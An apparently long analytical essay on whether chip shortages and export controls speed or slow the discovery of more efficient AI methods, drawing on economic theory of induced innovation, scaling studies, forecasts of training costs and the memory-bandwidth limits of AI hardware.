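One answer is that a dearer input often takes up a larger share of the bill. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, sets out the models that economists built on this idea in the 1960s. With labour and compute as the two inputs, the firm chooses its research to maximise

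(1 − s) × improvement in the use of labour + s × improvement in the use of compute

where s is compute's share of costs. If compute makes up half of costs, using it 10% more efficiently reduces the bill by about 5%. If compute makes up 80%, the same improvement is worth about 8%, so the laboratory should move some of its researchers to saving compute. This requires that the laboratory can't easily replace compute with something else, because otherwise a higher price could leave compute with a smaller share.

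Acemoglu considers the firm's objective in these models hard to justify. Later models, in which specialised inventors sell technology to other firms, can lead to the opposite conclusion. In one, by Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti, all research takes place in rich countries, and inventors design technology for skilled workers because those countries have many of them. By the same logic, inventors will design methods that use vast numbers of chips if their best customers own that many.

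In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg (1969) accepted that the wish to cut costs is too general to explain what people invent. He looked instead at bottlenecks, which show engineers exactly where the problem is. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited a new steel for cutting tools that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22 for heavy cuts. Existing machine tools could not withstand the strain, so manufacturers soon redesigned the machines' frames, transmissions and controls. In early steelmaking, the bottom of the Bessemer converter wore out after one to three uses, and the whole vessel had to cool before a man could climb in and repair it. Alexander Holley designed a removable bottom, which kept the expensive equipment working.

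AI has similar bottlenecks. For example, if chips calculate faster than memory can supply them with data, their owner knows what to fix. But both of Rosenberg's examples are improvements to existing machines, so they are better evidence that LLMs will become more efficient than that something will replace them. Rosenberg also warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

### A fixed quota of chips

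Salter's objection depends on a firm being able to buy as much of each input as it wants, which it cannot do under a quota. The economist William Fellner, whom Rosenberg quotes, stated this condition, writing that the result holds "with no factor rationing to individual firms".

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on compute, and its engineers find a method that does the same work with 30% less. The laboratory can save $30 million a year, or it can keep all its chips and do about 43% more work (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). Without the method, that extra work would cost $43 million a year. If the laboratory can buy as much compute as it wants, the method can't be worth more than that, because the laboratory could buy the chips instead.

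Under a quota, the method still gives the laboratory 43% more effective compute, but the laboratory could not have bought the same increase at any price. If the increase lets it build a model that earns another $200 million, the method is worth up to $200 million. A plan that saves $30 million in salaries is still worth only $30 million, because the laboratory can't spend the savings on chips. The laboratory now has a strong reason to prefer research that saves compute, as Hicks predicted.

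A strict quota is an extreme case. Export controls resemble a strict quota if buyers cannot get the chips any other way, while a shortage that raises prices for everyone is closer to Hicks's original argument. The example also explains why a laboratory would want such a method but does not show whether its researchers can find one.

### Two early forecasts

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that rising costs would soon force the field towards more efficient methods. Their theoretical argument was that large neural networks benefit from having more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least as the square of the amount of data. According to statistical theory, error falls at best in inverse proportion to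 the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute.

They attributed deep learning's heavy use of computation to the flexibility of neural networks. In one of their simulations, only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the result. A model given the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A model given all 1,000 needed 1,500, or 175 with a penalty for using unnecessary factors. Expert knowledge can therefore save a great deal of data and compute, but a model limited to the wrong factors eventually stops improving, much as Sutton says handcrafted systems do.

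In practice, progress had required even more compute than the theory suggested. Thompson and colleagues examined 1,058 papers and estimated that halving the error on ImageNet, a photograph-labelling benchmark, took about 500 times the compute. A rougher method, based on the hardware and time used for training, gave an even steeper increase. They projected that reducing the error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost around $100 billion. Reaching 1% would cost about 10²⁰ dollars, roughly a million times the world's annual output. They expected that, rather than pay this, researchers would make deep learning much more efficient or move to other kinds of machine learning.

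Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended a different trend. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. They priced that trend at the rates Google charged for renting its AI chips:

| Date on the trend line | Cost of the largest training run |
| --- | --- |
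| End of 2021 | Over $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the US National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, the Apollo programme's annual share of GDP in today's terms |
| June 2026 | More than the whole US economy produces in a year |

Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips would run out sooner, because by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as estimated, this would happen only a year later. Lohn and Musser also doubted that developers could keep coordinating so many chips on one training run. They expected progress to depend increasingly on better algorithms and on systems designed for particular problems,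 such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's chips.

The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months did break. That rate is more than elevenfold growth a year, but in the years before 2025 the compute behind leading models grew about fourfold a year. GPT-3 had already used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later found that growth had slowed at the start of the 2020s and reported signs of limited demand for the largest models.

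However, companies did not give up on scale. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach (2026) puts the latest round of spending by the largest cloud companies on AI chips and related infrastructure at $500 billion. That money pays for many training runs and for serving customers, so it isn't comparable with the cost of one model in the table. But it shows that companies were willing to spend far more than these forecasts implied.

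Methods improved at the same time, but it is unclear whether they improved faster than before. Lohn and Musser report that the compute needed to match the 2012 image classifier AlexNet fell 25-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Thompson and colleagues estimated a tenfold improvement in three years, or about 2.2-fold a year. The later estimate for language models is higher, at about threefold a year, but it may not show the acceleration that both forecasts called for, because it concerns different tasks and other estimates are lower. The gains that Patel and Han credit to better data and better recipes, for example, come to about 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 if the two multiply.

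Efficiency research also became more valuable as spending grew, even without a shortage. At Lohn and Musser's prices, a method that cut training costs by 30% would have saved about $500,000 on GPT-3, enough to pay a few researchers. On a $450 million training run, the same method would save $135 million. This fits the argument from cost shares better than the argument from quotas. One method Lohn and Musser mentioned, which combines many smaller "expert" networks, has since become common, including at DeepSeek. They also expected a turn towards specialised systems, but developers have continued to put most of their money into general ones.

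### How hardware chooses ideas

If the best method already exists but runs badly on today's chips, experiments on those chips will make it look like a failure. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that this has happened before and may be happening now.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time suited them badly because they handled instructions one after another and moved data through a single channel to memory. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) could do this, but engineers had developed them for video games and animation, and researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another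 team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Meanwhile, much of the field worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. Hooker argues that it was popular partly because it suited the computers and programming languages of the time. This history only partly supports the idea that scarcity brings new methods. A lack of suitable hardware led researchers to different methods, but neural networks overtook those methods once the right kind of compute became abundant.

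Hooker worries that specialised AI chips now make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to recognise objects from different angles better than standard image networks. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are designed for large matrix multiplications. When she wrote, designing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million. A chip is worth making only if its use will last more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about text diffusion, another way of generating text, which may lose to transformers partly because it lacks efficient hardware.

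Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Her best reason to keep looking is the human brain, which has more than 85 billion neurons but uses about as much power as an electric shaver. The brain shows that much more efficient intelligence is physically possible, though not that anyone is close to building it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware, because new algorithms can create a market for the chips they need.

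A shortage of GPUs does not by itself correct the bias that Hooker describes. Laboratories with fewer GPUs still use GPUs, and may become less willing to use them for ideas that run badly on them. Her argument would apply more directly if a shortage led laboratories to use a different type of chip, on which other methods might do well.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's more recent essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, challenges the belief that more training compute reliably gives a better model. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). In her newer examples, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. According to Dubach, she finds the same pattern in two years of submissions to the Open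 LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Cohere developed Aya, and Hooker formerly led Cohere Labs (MBI Deep Dives, *Scaling Law Skepticism*).

These comparisons show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence that compute is a poor guide, because a small model can train on far more text than a large one. If the small Llama 3 received the 15 trillion tokens reported for its 70-billion-parameter version, its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than twice what GPT-3 used, although GPT-3 is over 20 times the size. Rankings can also overstate progress if developers train with the tests in mind, as Sutskever suspects they do.

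Defenders of scale reply that small models often learn from large ones. In distillation, developers train a small model to match the probabilities a large model gives each possible next token. Ordinary text shows only the word its writer chose, but a large model might give 60% to "car", 30% to "van" and almost nothing to "piano", so the small model also learns that "van" was a reasonable alternative. Developers can also have a large model write worked solutions, discard the wrong ones and train a small model on the rest. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models from its large one this way.

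When a small model has learned from a large one, the compute used to train it leaves out much of the compute that produced its abilities. If hardware limits stopped developers from building better large models, small models would eventually stop improving in this way. Hooker's evidence is still relevant, though, because one large model can teach many small ones, and some of the improvement in small models comes from better data and training methods that need no larger model. Developers with few chips can use all of these.

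### The argument about export controls

The claim that scarcity leads to better methods became a policy argument in January 2025, after DeepSeek released models that it said had taken far less compute than leading American ones. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for several years, partly to slow Chinese progress in AI. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the restrictions "may actually be accelerating" that progress.

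American companies can spend lavishly on chips, which "means less pressure to use those resources efficiently". Chinese engineers can't reach the top by adding more advanced chips, so they "are innovating in ways that their computing-rich American counterparts are not". Brookings makes the general claim that "scarcity fosters innovation". DeepSeek's founder had also linked limited resources to research on new model structures.

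Brookings said the argument depends on DeepSeek's reported training costs being accurate, and mentioned unproven suggestions that the company had more compute than it disclosed. The article also criticises the controls because China has a robust black market in chips and its companies can rent computing power abroad. Both criticisms weaken the argument that scarcity leads to new methods, since a laboratory that can smuggle or rent chips has less need to invent ways around a shortage. Companies with plenty of chips were also making their models more efficient, so DeepSeek's success alone doesn't show how much the controls contributed.

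The controls could have led to better methods without accelerating progress, and analysts at RAND have disputed that they accelerated it. Suppose a quota leaves a laboratory with half the chips it would otherwise have bought. A method that cuts the compute needed for the same work by 30% would bring the laboratory back to only 71% of the effective compute it would have had. To come out ahead, it would have to cut the compute needed by more than half, using methods it wouldn't have found without the quota.

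Brookings expects China to benefit further once it can make its own leading chips, because it will then have both efficient methods and plenty of compute. That benefit depends on finding methods that remain worthwhile when compute is plentiful, and Hicks thought such methods were uncommon. If DeepSeek keeps publishing its work, American laboratories, which already have the chips, can use these methods too.

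## The case that hardware limits will slow new methods

A shortage of chips could give researchers more reason to look for better methods but also make those methods harder to find. *DeepSeek's Lesson*, a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, made this argument in February 2025 in reply to the claim that export controls had backfired. Lin and Heim accept that scarcity may encourage efficiency, but point out that it also restricts experiments and large training runs. If less compute led to better innovation, they argue, startups with little compute would lead the field, but the leaders are companies that have spent over $500 million on AI chips.

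This test is good evidence that a shortage of chips is not an advantage overall. It is weaker evidence about how a shortage affects the search for new methods, because the companies with the most chips also have the most researchers and data. A startup could also find a better method but lack the chips to build a leading model with it. A cleaner test would compare laboratories with similar staff and different numbers of chips.

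DeepSeek doesn't provide that test either. According to RAND, DeepSeek bought 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the controls began, and trained its V3 model on H800s, which matched the performance of the restricted H100 and remained legal to export until October 2023. Its founder said the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. Efficiency had also been improving long before anyone restricted chips. Lin and Heim cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months for 12 years, a total reduction of about 262,000-fold. The leading laboratories were buying more and more hardware for most of that time.

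The full argument has two steps. Finding a method takes experiments, which take compute, and some methods pay off only in large training runs.

### Finding a method

To test an idea for a better network, a researcher usually trains models with and without the change at several sizes and compares them. Most ideas fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models give similar proportions.

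Suppose a laboratory has enough compute each year for ten training runs the size of its best model. It uses one for the model itself and nine for experiments. Each experiment takes 1% of a full run, so the laboratory can test 900 ideas. If it loses half its chips but must keep the final run the same size to match its rivals, it has four runs' worth of compute left for experiments, which reduces the number of tests by more than half, to 400.

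The laboratory might drop its least promising experiments first, and would then lose less than half of its discoveries. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the experiments matter, and Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the mix of experiments they run.

Researchers can save compute by running smaller experiments, but the results can be misleading. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Conversely, training on human feedback and training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but both became very important for models the size of GPT-4. Researchers could have had these ideas earlier, but they needed larger models to find out that they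 worked.

Some important ideas need little hardware, as Sutskever's example of the original transformer shows, and Barnett has catalogued how much hardware other innovations required. But a small experiment can show that an idea is promising without showing how much it will help in a run thousands of times larger.

### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model pretraining between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version (a procedure called ablation), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

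The differences were small. A modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters in response to errors, gave a 1.67-fold saving. A newer way of representing each token's position in the text gave a 1.44-fold saving, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold saving. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying them, including the step from the older LSTM design to an early transformer, predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the changes made since 2017 alone, the prediction was 3.55 and the measurement 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine fits the other parts badly, so the car runs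 worse than the original Model T did, and the experimenter gives the modern engine too much credit. Patel and Han found a similar shortfall. Separate gains from better data and better model recipes would multiply to about 1.9-fold a year, but the two together gave only 1.57-fold.

Adding published estimates for better datasets, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks raised the total from 7.9 to about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

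Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The loss above the floor fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes 19% of that loss for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the transformer's lead grows with compute. At the loss used in the ablations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and the fitted curves give a figure of about 77 for the training runs of 2017. Removing the transformer's newer components hardly changed its exponent (−0.089).

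The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's way of dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. Here the researchers calculated the gain instead of training models. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct, worked out the loss that a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice, and then calculated how much less compute the Chinchilla split would need to reach it. At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their reconstruction is as follows (the separate shares are arithmetic from the gains):

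| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a log scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

They use a log scale because the gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts as twice a tenfold one. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which could be due to better data, many small inventions or an error in the slopes. The 22,000 figure may also be too high, since Whitfill has argued that correcting for a bias in the data could reduce it about tenfold.

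If this is right, a developer with little compute has gained far less from a decade of research than the usual figures suggest. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Measured progress can also continue when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods but more and more compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

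The main weakness is that the estimate extrapolates from small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying their slope to the models of 2023 means extending it by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. A better-tuned LSTM might also have scaled better, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and put little effort into LSTMs. The evidence that some methods gain from scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 3,360.

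Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make efficiency gains harder to discover as well as harder to use, because a method that greatly improves large training runs can show only a modest gain in small ones. Their own experiment partly counts against this. They could see that the transformer's curve was steeper using eight old Nvidia V100 GPUs for three days. A poorly funded lab could do the same if it knew which idea to test and compared slopes instead of single results. The Chinchilla split would have been harder to find this way, because it gave almost no gain at the scale of Kaplan's experiments.

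Other methods may also depend on scale. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, multi-query attention saves memory, which matters a great deal in large models but little in small ones. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the AI research organisation Forethought, argues that Gundlach and colleagues probably understated this dependence by giving mixture-of-experts networks a fixed twofold gain. One later study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates disagree badly, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Nobody has published a comparable curve for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but the method probably needs a model large enough to solve some of the problems.

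Forethought also suggests that more compute makes good methods easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer until now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin with today's compute. A laboratory limited to small runs would need better judgement to recognise the same idea.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. In the LessWrong discussion *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one reader concluded that rapid progress from software alone is unlikely. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the gains (the figure in an earlier version, which extrapolated to 2025), nobody can say what another such change would do. Both inferences are reasonable. Two large changes in a decade are too few to estimate how often they happen, but growth in compute clearly made both more valuable.

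### If compute grew more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the argument into a forecast of the time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A:

Y = F(A × C)

They then assume that methods improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute E and on how good the methods already are:

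dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter β measures how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, A keeps rising and its growth rate falls towards zero. For the growth rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as quickly as E^λ, so in the long run

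growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Compute therefore affects the horizon both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through better methods. With the paper's figures for OpenAI, λ/β is about 0.95, and a 1% increase in effective compute (A × C) lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. If training and experimental compute both grow by 1%, methods eventually improve by 0.95%, so effective compute rises by 1.95% and the horizon by about 0.9%. Halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of methods, so the horizon grows half as fast.

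The calculation works only if each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same methods. A single slope fitted the data well, though the horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

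The main scenario is based on OpenAI's spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this scenario, compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. Models that complete such tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on that trend. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and even models that complete week-long tasks half the time arrive seven years late instead of two.

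The forecast's dates are already outdated because it assumed a doubling every seven months, and later measurements put the doubling time at about four. Going from the present 16-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months at the current rate. If compute growth halves today and the model is right, each doubling takes eight months and the same increase takes 27 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 28 months at the faster rate and 56 at the slower one. The delay is greater for longer tasks because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown.

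The model's easiest assumption to challenge is that experimental compute is the only input to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out rapid progress from software alone. They also tested a version that includes human researchers. In that version, if compute growth halves and staff numbers keep growing as before, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

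Neither version allows for induced innovation. If a shortage made researchers choose their experiments more carefully, each unit of experimental compute would produce more progress, but the model holds the relationship between compute and progress fixed. It therefore estimates how much progress would be lost in a slowdown if researchers went on working as they do now, whereas Hicks argues that they would change how they work.

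### More researchers and no more chips

Many of the replies come from a debate about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster while the hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to this scenario. If vast numbers of automated researchers could make rapid progress without more chips, hardware limits would matter much less to the search for new methods.

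Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent methods make past progress look faster than it would have been on fixed hardware. He thinks the error is small, guessing that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods. The error would be large if they measured each method against a baseline from many years and many orders of magnitude ago.

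In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain on fixed hardware is 2.5 times.

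This is a good answer to the worry about measurement, although the size of the correction depends on numbers that Davidson made up and that companies have not published. It doesn't settle whether the company would have found the 2026 methods without the 2026 hardware. Researchers with only 2025 compute might have run fewer experiments or rejected a method that looked unimpressive at that scale. The corrected calculation still treats discoveries made with growing hardware as if researchers would have made them with fixed hardware.

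The rest of the dispute is about whether research labour can replace experimental compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits progress.

A small example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that labour and compute matter equally and a laboratory starts with one unit of each. It then loses half its compute. If the elasticity is 2, it can restore its research effort by hiring 67% more researchers. If the elasticity is 0.5, effort is

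2 / (1/compute + 1/labour)

and with half a unit of compute it can approach its old level but never regain it, however many people the laboratory hires. If compute instead stays at one unit and labour grows a millionfold, effort rises about 250,000-fold with an elasticity of 2 and not quite twofold with an elasticity of 0.5.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their simplest model gave 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose.

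Their other model uses the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, instead of raw compute. The cost of these experiments had risen faster than wages because the models grew so quickly, yet companies had devoted a larger share of spending to them. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

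The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff counts do not separate researchers from everyone else. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments suggests a ratio closer to nine to one. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results. This is especially a problem for the estimate based on experiments, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of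 automated AI research published in October, leaves bottlenecks in training and experimental compute to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by asking how much each improvement in AI already speeds up AI research. They calculate that progress could accelerate without more people or chips if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. They use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. This rough calculation suggests that progress would still slow today if the number of people and chips stopped growing, though the figure seems to be rising.

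They also expect AI to help more with research that is easy to test. A program can quickly check whether new code runs a trained model faster, but testing a new network design takes expensive training runs. Automated researchers may therefore produce a burst of small efficiency gains and then stall. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the largest past gains came from changes that are expensive to test.

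Better training data may be a way around the bottleneck. Epoch AI suggests that an automated laboratory might make rapid progress by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, without larger training runs. Patel and Han report a similar suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test many changes to pretraining data. Those tests still use compute, and the effects of changing the data can also depend on scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from a bigger and messier collection.

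## How near the hardware limits are

In December 2025, two researchers who specialise in making models run efficiently on graphics chips published opposing views on how soon hardware would become scarce. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the field had one or two more years of scaling left. Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers were using only a small part of the capacity of the chips they already had.

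### Dettmers: calculating is cheap, moving data is not

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the premise that "computation is physical". A processor has to fetch data from storage and then combine it with other data. Smaller transistors have made combining data very efficient, but they help much less with fetching it, because the resources needed grow with the square of the distance. Dettmers gives the example of caches, the processor's own stores of data, which come in several sizes that use the same technology. The larger ones are slower only because the data is farther away.

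In the chip designer Mark Horowitz's widely used estimates, a 16-bit multiplication takes about 1 picojoule of energy, while fetching data from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

He argues that graphics chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once. One is storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the data that has to move. The steps to 8 and 4 bits each halve it again. Tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers in one operation. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) puts stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and another unit moves data while the processor calculates. Below 4 bits, he says, designers can only trade memory against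 computing speed. He expects the gains from better ways of connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Finally, each equal improvement in a model requires multiplying the compute, as the scaling laws also imply. While chips improved exponentially, they roughly offset this growth, and laboratories made steady progress with steadily rising spending. If chips stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially to sustain that progress, which Dettmers concludes can continue for one or perhaps two years.

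His title claims more than this argument supports. He requires AGI to do physical work, which several definitions in use leave out, and he accepts that scaling still improves models. He also considers the transformer "close to physically optimal", so he thinks researchers who reached a hardware limit would have few new methods left to discover.

The claim about moving data is well supported. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit computing speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose 17-fold. Google's AI chips show a similar gap, with about 50 times the computing speed of the 2017 version but only 12 times the bandwidth.

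The claim that chips no longer improve is harder to defend. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, list the memory used in each Nvidia generation, from which the maximum bandwidth follows (the products themselves run somewhat slower):

| Nvidia generation | Memory stacks | Maximum per stack (GB per second) | Maximum per chip (GB per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volta | 4 | 307 | 1,228 |
| Ampere | 5 | 461 | 2,305 |
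| Hopper | 5 | 819 | 4,095 |
| Blackwell | 8 | 1,254 | 10,032 |
| Rubin (2026) | 8 | 2,048 | 16,384 |

Rubin also performs about 3.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the first Blackwell chips. Performance per dollar has therefore improved unless Rubin costs at least 3.3 times as much, which would be a very large increase, although big buyers negotiate prices in private. Part of the gain probably came from moving the networking circuits onto separate chips, which freed space for calculation. Nvidia can do that only once, so Dettmers could add it to his list.

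His argument about the cost of memory is better supported. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the equivalent price of ordinary memory more than halved between 2022 and 2025. HBM, the memory AI chips need most, was getting more expensive even before the shortage of 2026.

### The memory bottleneck in numbers

An LLM writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia, give the time this takes as

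reading time = (bytes of parameters + bytes of stored context) / memory bandwidth

The step takes at least this long, and longer if the calculation is slower than the reading. Communication between chips adds further delay.

A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, takes up 70 GB if each parameter is stored in one byte. The chip must read all 70 GB for every token. At Rubin's maximum of 16,384 GB a second, this takes 4.3 milliseconds, so one chip can write at most about 234 tokens a second for a single user. The calculation for each token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. Rubin can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it finishes the calculation in about 8 microseconds, and its calculating circuits are idle 99.8% of the time.

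Reiner Pope, the head of a chip startup, makes the same point in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. He says the delay can't be shorter than the time needed to read all the parameters, and that HBM is "not getting hugely better".

Companies reduce the waste by serving many users together. The chips read the parameters once to compute everyone's next token. But each user has a separate context, and the system must also read the intermediate results it has stored for every earlier token in that context. In Davies and colleagues' figures for a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 64,000-token context takes 15.75 GB per user, and the parameters take about 377 GB. With one user, the system reads 393 GB per token. With 32 users, it reads 881 GB for 32 tokens, or 27.5 GB each. Serving 32 users together therefore reduces the data read per token by a factor of about 14, rather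 than 32, and the gain shrinks as contexts get longer.

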